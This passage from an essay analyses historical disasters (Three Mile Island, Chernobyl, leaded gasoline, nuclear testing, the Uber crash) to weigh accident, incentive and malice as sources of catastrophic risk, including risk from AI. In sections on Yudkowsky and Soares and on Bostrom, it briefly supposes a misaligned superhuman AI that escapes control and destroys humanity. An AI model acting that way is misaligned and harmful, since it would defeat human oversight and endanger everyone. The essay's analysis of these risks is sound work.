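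He was concerned with systems that have two properties. The first is *complex interaction*, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. For example, two pumps may share a power supply, so a fault in one can disrupt the other. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that each step follows the last quickly and with little slack, so nobody can pause the process to work out what has gone wrong. A university has complex interaction but loose coupling, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant has both properties.

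Testing cannot remove the problem, partly because parts can fail in so many combinations. A plant with only 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible sets of three. Nearly all of them are harmless, but no engineer can check them all. Sooner or later a few small failures will combine in a way nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled system they will spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he thought they were rare. Even a rare accident is a serious danger if the system can kill thousands of people.

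Perrow also doubted that better management could solve this, because he thought an organization could not demand both improvisation and immediate obedience from the same staff. When interactions are complex, the people on the spot need freedom to improvise because no manual covers the situation. But if the system is also tightly coupled, they have no time to improvise and must carry out prepared orders at once.

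### Three Mile Island, step by step

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two loops of water. The first carried heat from the core to the second, where water turned to steam and drove a turbine. The water in the first loop was kept under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, workers were trying to clear a blocked filter in the turbine loop when its pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started within seconds, but two valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier blocked their water. With nothing to carry its heat away, the core loop grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let the pressure out, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fuel still gave off heat from radioactive decay, as it always does after a shutdown.

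The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the valve was no longer receiving power to open, but the operators thought it meant the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. More emergency pumps came on automatically to replace it, but the operators cut their flow because a gauge showed the water level rising and they had been trained to fear overfilling the loop. The level was rising because steam forming around the core was pushing water up toward the gauge. No instrument measured the water in the core itself, and more than a hundred alarms were going off. By the time someone closed a backup valve, the top of the core was out of the water. About half the fuel eventually melted, although the reactor building held in most of the radioactivity.

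The Three Mile Island accident fits Perrow's theory closely. Each failure was minor, and the operators' worst mistake was a sensible response to what they could see. But the accident was less of a surprise than the theory suggests. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the problem after about twenty minutes, with the reactor at low power. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged his colleagues to warn its customers, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. A clear memo might have prevented the accident, even though it is the standard example of an unavoidable one. Perrow could reply that large organizations produce many worried memos and cannot tell in advance which one will matter. That is a good reason to expect some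 accident eventually, but it does not make any particular accident unavoidable.

### The high-reliability reply

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that rarely had disasters but should have had them regularly if Perrow was right. They looked at air traffic control, nuclear power operations and the Navy's aircraft carriers. Serious accidents on carriers are uncommon, even though jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is young and leaves within a few years.

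The researchers credited habits that people can learn. Crews train constantly, several people watch the same operation, and everyone treats a small error as a warning. The lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop a landing. Orders normally come from the top, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. If that is right, it answers Perrow's point about management, because an organization can switch between strict procedure and improvisation.

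Perrow's side replied that aircraft carriers and control towers repeat the same operations thousands of times and learn quickly when something goes wrong. Governments will also pay for their safety, and a carrier does not lose customers by landing fewer planes. Perrow's side also argued that the backup devices these organizations rely on can do harm by adding complexity, leading each person to assume that somebody else is checking, and encouraging managers to run the system faster.

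The argument is hard to settle because one side can explain any accident as the inevitable result of the system, and the other can explain it as proof that the organization was not reliable enough. The Berkeley studies show that good practice can make some very dangerous work much safer, but they give less reason to expect good practice from a company racing its competitors with a product nobody has used before. It also matters how bad the worst accident could be. Perrow was willing to keep and improve chemical plants and air travel, but he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

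### Chernobyl and leaded gasoline as warnings about AI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, say they expect a superhuman AI to destroy humanity, but not out of malice. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) includes their comparison with orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests because they want the land.

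The book uses the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine to show why such a machine would be hard to control. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task with three unforgiving kinds of engineering: space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. According to *Book Review*, the features of a reactor that worry them are fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications.

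Chernobyl had all of them, and the disaster began with a test meant to make the plant safer. If the plant lost its outside electricity, backup power would take about 45 seconds to start running the cooling pumps. According to a passage from Serhii Plokhy's history, quoted in The Frumious Consortium's *Chernobyl by Serhii Plokhy* (2023), engineers wanted to learn whether a turbine still spinning down could fill the gap. For the test, the operators ran the reactor at low power, where it was unstable, and withdrew most of the control rods that held the reaction back. In this design, extra steam in the core sped up the reaction, which produced more heat and so more steam. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went back in, but a fault in them increased the reaction for a split second, as Adam Higginbotham, who wrote another history of the accident, explained in Science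 Friday's *The Disastrous Days of April 1986*. The reactor's destruction happened too fast for the plant's instruments to record.

Nobody at Chernobyl wanted an explosion, and many of those involved were skilled, but Soviet designers had seen the fault in the control rods at another plant in 1983 and had not fixed it. The operators that night did not know how dangerous the shutdown button could be. A system in which officials kept bad news to themselves explains this better than complexity does. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Chernobyl, along with the Titanic, as a case of people refusing to believe that something horrible could have happened, and the evidence for that is at least as good.

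The book uses leaded gasoline differently, to show that people who wait for certainty about AI may wait until the damage is done. *Book Review* relates that there were clear signs that adding lead to fuel was a bad idea, but no definitive proof, so companies kept adding it for decades. But uncertainty was only part of the history. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, scientists at several universities repeatedly warned Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley of General Motors about the poison before it went on sale in 1923. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, describes how the industry ignored early warnings and financed scientists willing to support it. After refinery workers died in 1924, its executives falsely claimed that there was no alternative. The European Environment Agency counts 50 to 70 years between one researcher's public warning in 1925 and the phase-out in the United States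 and Europe.

Leaded gasoline is a poor example of an honest mistake, because its makers accepted the harm. They did not aim to poison children, but they had good reason to expect that some people would suffer and strong financial reasons to deny it. The case therefore supports the incentive view more than the accident view. It is also a reason to doubt that companies will report the dangers of their own products.

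Critics also object to how the book chooses its cases. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that many predicted catastrophes never came, from Malthus's forecasts about population to the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky himself once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. A list of ignored warnings that came true does not show how often ignored warnings come true. Y2K is an awkward counterexample, though, because programmers spent years fixing the bug, and a prevented disaster looks much like a false alarm. Shariatmadari grants that someone who repeatedly predicts doom may still be right.

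Kraus worries more about mistaken parallels. In an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons cannot copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that this is another analogy, and that someone could counter that nuclear weapons came from explosives, while AI has so far come from fairly harmless chat assistants. This reply seems fair. Chernobyl shows how operators can lose control of a fast process with narrow margins, but whether AI will be such a process depends on facts about AI.

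### What misuse and accident leave out

By 2019, many analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. The natural remedies are then to keep the technology away from that person or to make the engineer more careful. But often the risk would be about the same if any one person had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set it off.

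The historical example for this view is the First World War. In 1914 the armies of continental Europe relied on railways to carry millions of reservists to the frontiers. Staff officers had worked out interlocking timetables years in advance, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. A country that hesitated might face a fully mobilized army with only half of its own. Mobilizing in self-defense therefore looked to neighboring countries like preparation for an attack, and they had little time to check. On this account, the railways helped to start the war and to widen it, even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

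Historians still argue about this, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. On August 1, 1914, the German emperor, Wilhelm II, briefly believed that France might stay out of the war and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. After the war, Hermann von Staab, the general who had headed the railway division, published a book to show that his trains could have done it. If Staab was right, the timetables constrained Moltke less than he claimed. Some historians go further and argue that leaders in Berlin wanted a war, or at least willingly risked one. The 1914 case makes it believable that a technology can shorten the time for decisions and make defense look like attack, but it is much weaker evidence that these effects caused the war.

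The possible parallel with AI is in nuclear deterrence, where AI might help a state track the submarines and mobile missiles that its rival relies on to strike back after an attack. A rival that feared losing these weapons could then feel pressure to use them first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself, and the resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

Competition can also make AI itself more dangerous. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite later findings that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing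 the unit. The final report from federal safety investigators, published later in 2019, found more wrong with the software than this account implies. The program kept reclassifying the woman, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

In a post explaining structural risk, Whittlestone and a co-author treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that reading, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. This makes it hard to show that incentives have done more damage than malice, because a single disaster can count toward both.

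### The cotton gin

The cotton gin is a good example of that problem. Eli Whitney's 1793 machine removed the seeds from a kind of cotton that grew well across the inland American South but took a very long time to clean by hand. Faster cleaning made the crop extremely profitable, so the machine saved labor in cleaning but raised the demand for labor in planting and picking, which planters forced enslaved people to do. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million by 1860.

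Whitney seems to have built the gin mainly to get rich, although a popular version of the story says he hoped to reduce slave labor. He did not intend to strengthen slavery, but the people who bought, sold and whipped the workers harmed them knowingly and deliberately. Someone who asks who hurt the victims can reasonably count the gin as evidence about malice and greed, and someone who asks why slavery grew so much after 1793 can reasonably count it as evidence about incentives.

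The case also shows that incentives do not determine what happens. British mills bought huge quantities of American cotton, yet Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. The cotton gin increased the profit from a form of cruelty that American law allowed, and a different law would have changed how people used the machine.

Long-term changes are harder to trace to anyone's decision. A researcher who posts online as bgarfinkel notes that nobody decided, ten thousand years ago, that farming would displace hunting and gathering, complex states would arise or slavery would become common. He thinks competition and chance have kept every generation from choosing its future, so it is unclear what people mean when they fear that humanity will "lose control" of its future to AI. AI could lead to an outcome most people dislike even if the systems did roughly what their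 users asked. He compares this with the Baruch Plan, which he thinks failed much more because of politics than because of the bomb's design.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's early ranking of nanotechnology risks put deliberate misuse first, but he later gave incentives a much larger place. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic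 output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger depends on three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, there is no dependable way to solve global cooperation problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Most actors respond to money, power and convenience, but a very few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom describes four ways a technology could be disastrous under these conditions.

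| Type | Imagined case | What causes the devastation | Is malice needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want to destroy, and very many people are able to | Usually, though some might act from delusion or curiosity |
| 2a | Whichever nuclear power strikes first survives almost unharmed | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something enormously destructive | No, incentives are enough |
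| 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | A great many actors each do slight damage because it pays them | No, incentives are enough |
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | People misjudge a hidden risk | No, and bad incentives are not needed either |

In Bostrom's scheme, Type 1 is dangerous even if the motive to attack is rare, because so many people could build the easy bomb. If 50 million people could build it and one in 100,000 of them would use it, there would be 500 attackers. If only nine governments could launch a first strike, the same proportion would give almost no chance of an attack. The danger in Type 2a comes instead from ordinary motives, such as fear of the other side, that would lead most governments in that position to attack.

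Accidents and incentives are harder to separate. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the mistake had been in the calculation about the atmosphere. He then imagines that the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1 percent chance of igniting it and would have needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler would not. If they had gone ahead and destroyed the world, nobody would have intended it, but the race would have been part of the cause.

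Bostrom therefore calls a disaster Type 0 only if the key actors would have gone ahead even had they been able to coordinate. Three Mile Island seems to pass this test, since a utility with no competitors could easily have had the same stuck valve and misleading light. The Uber crash probably does not, because engineers with no rivals would have had less reason to turn off the brakes. Leaded gasoline also fails if safer additives were available and one rule could have bound every refiner. Many AI developers say they cannot slow down alone. If one of them built a catastrophically misaligned system under that pressure, it would be an accident that the race had made likely.

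These are thought experiments, so they cannot show how often each kind of disaster happens. Two of the four types need only incentives, but those two could account for more or less than half the danger.

### Whether "structure" excuses people

A reader of Whittlestone's post objected to how people describe the Uber crash. He found it hard to imagine that the engineers did not realize they were making the cars less safe. He thought they had decided to put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it made little difference or that their jobs left them no choice. Whittlestone's co-author largely agreed, and replied that things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three.

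The complaint applies well beyond Uber. Moltke blamed his timetables, but his own staff had drawn them up. An executive who says that competition forced a dangerous product onto the market may also have set the deadline and the bonuses. Structural explanations can make a series of choices sound inevitable, and the people with the most power to change the incentives have the most to gain from these explanations.

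The usual reply is that removing one bad actor often changes very little. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* argues that getting rid of Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who pressed on with the fatal test, would not have been a simple solution, though it adds that this does not mean he should have kept his job. Having a responsible person in place may not prevent a disaster either. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, warned about their faulty seals as early as six months before the shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. His managers ignored him for most of that time, and the task force they eventually set up had no real power.

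The strength of this reply depends on how many other people are ready to take the same step. If hundreds of companies are selling a risky product, one owner's refusal to sell it makes little difference. A handful of managers decided to launch Challenger on an unusually cold morning, and a firm refusal from one of them might have saved the crew. A small number of companies build the most advanced AI, so their leaders' choices matter more than the avalanche comparison suggests, though less than if only one company were building it.

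The reply concerns prevention and doesn't change who is to blame. A person can be fully responsible for doing something that somebody else would otherwise have done. Governments can also hold people responsible and change incentives at the same time, because the prospect of a lawsuit or a prison sentence is itself an incentive, though it matters who faces it. In the Uber case, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the only person convicted was the backup driver, who had not been watching the road.

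### Margins for accidents, agreements for races

If accidents are the main danger, developers should test systems hard before relying on them, leave wide safety margins, and keep enough slack that people can stop a process and think. Someone who accepts Perrow's theory would add that AI systems should not control one another in long, fast chains, and that some systems are not worth building. *It's not how you use it* argues that this care has to begin with the design, because it is usually too late once people are using the finished product. The essay uses computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison to a space agency that sends a crew to another planet without first considering how they will survive there.

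A key disagreement between Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics is how much testing can achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to test safely tells developers little about one strong enough to kill everyone, much as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus answers that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp difference between the two. Developers could use each generation of systems to make the next one safer if abilities grow gradually, but if abilities jump, nobody might be able to correct the first serious failure.

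Testing and safety margins also take time, so they may not last in a race. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the machines' speed. A rival could say the same, and each side would then have to judge whether the other was keeping its word. Legislatures, regulators and courts can change incentives within a country, but no such authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think an international agreement needs a shared definition of the problem, a consensus on where to draw the line, technical means of monitoring compliance and a credible way to punish violations.

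Some of these remedies would worry people who see malice as the greater danger. Bostrom thinks full protection against Type 1 technologies would require constant surveillance of everyone, and that Type 2 dangers call for effective global governance. Anyone who accepts Amodei's warnings about AI-enabled tyranny has reason to fear what a government might do with those powers. A smaller conflict concerns secrecy. Companies prevent accidents by telling one another about their failures, as the reactor builder should have done after Davis-Besse, but a detailed account of how an AI model's safeguards failed could help someone who wants to defeat them.

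Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer two precedents for agreement. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear missiles, since each side's defenses gave the other a reason to build more missiles. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has lasted longer and is more encouraging. But only a few companies made most of those chemicals, and they were already developing substitutes to sell. A company that gave up building superintelligence would have nothing comparable to sell.

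## Sorting nuclear harm by intent

Testing either view against history requires deciding which deaths somebody intended. This is difficult with nuclear technology because many of the dead were killed by people who did not want to kill them but knew, or should have known, that some people would die.

The machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that the two usual labels leave out people who risk a disaster without intending one. ("X-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction.) He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology that can harm outsiders. Calling a resulting disaster an accident would make an obvious risk sound unpredictable, and calling it misuse would suggest a supervillain. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy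 the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some chance of it for a large personal benefit.

In a reply to the post, Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AI safety, pointed out that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought the word "structural" was the one that implied nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people would then just ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that make them less careful.

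Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the basic distinction, which he took to be whether the developers intended the bad outcome. He would call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of an AI system, because the dictator's wishes would have made no difference to the result. He also warned against replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who do not feel reckless would assume that the word did not apply to them.

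Shah is right about how "accident" is used in ordinary English. The presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island had the word in its name and still blamed many people. Bensinger's distinction is clear enough for asking whether an AI system will do what its developers want, but it is less useful for nuclear history. Krueger remarked in the same discussion that a known side effect is not an accident. Known side effects may have caused more nuclear deaths than anything else.

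Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the harm that AI could do to whole societies by who is accountable. If no single group is responsible for the technology, they attribute the harm to diffuse responsibility. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market. If one group is responsible, they ask whether it expected a major effect on society, then whether it expected a substantial risk, and then whether it meant to harm anyone. A group that foresaw the risk but did not intend harm has shown "willful indifference", like a company that keeps selling a profitable product while it damages users. If the group meant harm, the last question is whether it was acting for a state.

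Sorting nuclear harm by what the creators intended works well for fallout but badly for other nuclear cases. A hydrogen bomb's creators intend it to harm people, so a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft would go into the same category as Hiroshima.

### A scale from criminal law

Criminal law classifies particular acts by the state of mind behind them. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends borrowing its categories. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, defines four levels of blame. Harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen falls below all four.

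| Level | State of mind | Broader term |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The person's conscious object is to cause the harm | Deliberate harm |
| Acceptance | The person is practically certain that the harm will follow, and goes ahead for another reason | Accepted harm |
| Recklessness | The person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | Accident |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it | Accident |
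| Unforeseeable harm | A reasonable person would not have noticed the risk | Accident |

The code requires practical certainty for acceptance, and an official who approves one bomb test cannot be practically certain that its fallout will kill anyone. Over hundreds of tests and billions of people, some deaths may be practically certain, so the verdict can depend on whether one judges a single test or the whole program. Recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, so a general who thinks the tests kept the peace and a doctor in the Marshall Islands could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anybody was reckless. Both judgments are harder to make about large organizations, where people in one office often know about a danger that people in another have never heard of.

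### The bombed cities

Hiroshima and Nagasaki belong at the top of the scale. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) finds in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* that estimates of the deaths cluster around two totals. One, about 110,000, comes from American military investigators in the 1940s, who estimated 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. They relied heavily on school records to work out how the chance of dying fell with distance from the explosion, then applied the result to the number of people they thought had been in each city. Nobody knew that number well. Stafford Warren, who led the Manhattan Project's count, told Congress he was embarrassed that he could only offer a guess.

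In 1977 a group of Japanese and foreign scientists revised the death toll to include people whom the earlier statistics had missed, notably Korean forced laborers and commuters. They estimated that about 140,000 people died in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki, for a total of 210,000. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average these figures with the earlier, lower ones. Almost all the estimates count only deaths within several months of the bombings, so they leave out deaths from later cancers.

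The US government had no hostility toward the Korean laborers killed by the atomic bombs, but a government that aims a bomb at a city is targeting everyone there. Apart from the bombings and isolated poisonings, such as the murder of the Russian defector Alexander Litvinenko with polonium in 2006, very few nuclear deaths were intended.

### Fallout from weapons tests

Between 1945 and 1980 five countries exploded 504 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, with a combined yield equal to 440 million tons of TNT, according to Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land in American Scientist (2006). Fallout from the Nevada tests reached Americans mainly through milk. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and the iodine collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank the milk. The largest explosions, mostly in the Pacific and the Soviet Arctic, threw debris into the stratosphere,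 where it could stay for years before falling worldwide.

Doctors can rarely tell which cancers fallout caused, so scientists estimate the total. They multiply the estimated dose people received by a risk per unit of dose, drawn largely from studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors and medical patients. Most assume that the risk stays proportional to the dose, however small. Suppose that 1,000 millisieverts, a very large dose, adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. One millisievert, which is less than most people get from natural sources in a year, then adds 0.005 points. No study could detect that in one person, but if three billion people each received that dose, the estimate would be 150,000 deaths.

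The worldwide estimates are therefore large and uncertain. In *Is it Safe?*, a study for the humanitarian group Norwegian People's Aid, Casey-Maslen and Østern (2025) estimate that the tests will eventually cause at least two million cancer deaths, a quarter of which have already happened. Many of the rest would come far in the future, partly because the tests produced carbon-14, which takes 5,730 years to lose half its radioactivity. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* adds a similar number of deaths from heart attacks and strokes. In AFP's *They poisoned us*, Tilman Ruff, who wrote the study's chapter on radiation and health, said that the risks of radiation are much greater than people used to think. He also co-founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, so he is not neutral.

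Estimates for the United States are easier to compare. The American Scientist article gives about 22,000 cancers from external radiation, half of them fatal. It also gives about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer from the Nevada tests, with a 95 percent range of 11,300 to 212,000. Fewer than one in ten thyroid cancers are fatal. IEER, an American research institute critical of nuclear weapons programs, estimated about 17,000 deaths by combining official figures with its own.

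Keith Meyers, an economist, looked for changes in death rates where fallout had got into local milk, rather than extrapolating from small groups of patients. An early version of his work estimated 340,000 to 690,000 American deaths between 1951 and 1973, according to a news story that Portside reposted. That is at least twenty times IEER's total. His method can count deaths from causes that the dose calculations ignore, but it can also count deaths from anything else that happened to be worse in the same counties. The lower figures seem more credible, because his would mean that radiation was far deadlier for Americans than for the survivors of Hiroshima.

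IEER's figure also provides a rough check on the Norwegian one. If the whole world had suffered at the American rate, about 300,000 people would have died. That is fewer than the half million deaths that Casey-Maslen and Østern think have already happened, but of the same order of magnitude. The true number is probably lower than 300,000, because Americans were exposed to fallout from the Nevada tests as well as global fallout.

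These dose-based figures all depend on the assumption that even small doses do harm, which has become a political issue. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2026), in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, complains that the administration's distrust of regulation has drawn attention to a fringe theory that low doses are good for people. Even if doses below some threshold were merely harmless rather than beneficial, most of the two million deaths would drop out of the total.

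The tests' place on the scale changed as knowledge of fallout grew. Before 1950 officials gave little thought to worldwide fallout, so the harm it did came from ignorance or negligence. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published an estimate that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. His government tested a 50-megaton bomb in 1961. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, but France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, even though the evidence was by then publicly available.

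These later tests are the clearest cases of accepted harm. According to Casey-Maslen and Østern, the testing states have almost always played down the damage, sometimes deliberately and sometimes through negligence or ignorance. When they do acknowledge it, they usually describe it as a legitimate sacrifice for national security. That is close to a definition of accepted harm, although the people harmed were not the ones who decided to test.

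### Reactors and laboratories

The Chernobyl explosion and the radiation sickness that followed killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among roughly 600,000 of the most heavily exposed people. The following year, researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer predicted about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. Some estimates reach 60,000. The totals differ mainly because some include many more people who received tiny doses, so the totals depend on the same assumption as the fallout figures.

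Chernobyl belongs at more than one level. The designers who left a known fault in the control rods were reckless. The operators broke a rule about how many rods had to stay in the core, but nobody had told them about the fault, so they were negligent at worst.

Criticality accidents, which are unintended nuclear chain reactions, have killed three people at Los Alamos. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night against the rules, dropped a metal brick onto a ball of plutonium. The brick reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, and he died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same ball, using only a screwdriver blade to keep a gap open, a method colleagues had warned him about. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. In December 1958 Cecil Kelley switched on the stirrer in a tank that held far more plutonium than he had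 reason to expect. Stirring brought enough of it together to start a chain reaction, and he died within 35 hours.

Slotin was reckless, while Kelley seems to have been the victim of someone else's negligence. After Slotin's accident, the laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved the operators to a safe distance. It had a strong reason to do so quickly because it was losing its own people. The officials who approved weapons tests had less reason to act quickly, since they seldom lived downwind of the tests.

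| Harm | Estimated deaths | Main position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 110,000 to 210,000, almost all within months | Aim |
| Atmospheric testing | At least 2 million from cancer over time, perhaps 500,000 so far | Negligence at first, acceptance later |
| Chernobyl | About 30 within months, and 4,000 to 60,000 in the end | Recklessness and negligence |
| Criticality accidents at Los Alamos | 3 | Recklessness and negligence |

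Whether deliberate harm comes first therefore depends on how small doses of radiation affect people. If small doses kill in proportion to their size, the tests have probably killed at least as many people as the two bombs and will eventually kill many more. If small doses are harmless, the bombs have killed far more people than everything else in the table combined. Accidents come third on either assumption, so Chernobyl is a poor example of the typical nuclear disaster.

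### Two calculations about explosions nobody had seen

The physicists who designed the bombs had to rely on theory to predict explosions larger than any in history. They correctly concluded that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test.

Teller raised his worry about the atmosphere at a meeting that Oppenheimer led in Berkeley. The heat of a fission bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the heat from each fusion could keep the reaction spreading. Hans Bethe soon worked out that it would not spread, because the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than it produced energy. Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, more than a year after the Trinity test. They found that the losses exceeded the gains even under rather extreme assumptions about how readily nitrogen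 reacts. They added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so further work was highly desirable.

The physicists were not negligent, because they noticed the danger and investigated it. Whether they were reckless depends on how much risk remained. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there was ever such a probability.

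A number that small also cannot be the whole risk, because the calculation may be wrong. Toby Ord and two colleagues made this argument in a 2010 paper on very unlikely disasters. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of three in a million but has a one in a hundred chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the real risk is one in a thousand. The possible flaw adds ten in a million, so the total is about thirteen in a million, and most of it comes from doubt about the physicists' work.

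Bravo shows that such doubt was reasonable. The United States exploded the device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into tritium and helium and releases another neutron, which can cause further reactions. The extra tritium and neutrons made the explosion two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Harold Agnew, a physicist who worked on the test, later said that they had missed the reaction entirely.

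Radioactive ash began to fall on inhabited islands within hours. Children on Rongelap thought it was snow, the chemist Ivana Hughes told AFP. The American Scientist article does not apply its usual risk estimates to the 82 people on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae because their thyroid doses were so high. Among the roughly 14,000 people on the other islands, it projects 384 additional cancers from all the American tests there, mostly because of Bravo. More than half are thyroid cancers, which only 126 of these people would otherwise have developed. The ash also reached the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, and its radio operator died that September.

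Makhijani (2025) argues in *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands* that fallout reached the entire country, although the US government recognizes only three atolls for cancer screening. On the atolls that officials class as "low exposure", thyroid doses averaged 60 percent higher than those of people evacuated from Pripyat, the town beside Chernobyl.

The mistake about lithium was an accident by any definition, though probably a negligent one. The American Scientist article attributes the islanders' exposure to the unexpected yield and an unanticipated wind. But according to Makhijani (2022), who relies on a history of Rongelap by Barbara Rose Johnston and Holly Barker, the forecast had worsened a few hours before the test and put Rongelap, Ailinginae and Rongerik directly in the path of the fallout. The military went ahead anyway. It did not warn the islanders or, as it had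 for earlier tests, move them out beforehand, and it did not evacuate Rongelap until two days later. If that is right, the commanders were reckless, and would have been even if the bomb had performed as the physicists expected. Krueger's objection applies here, because calling Bravo an accident draws attention to the physics and away from the decision to fire.

### Near misses

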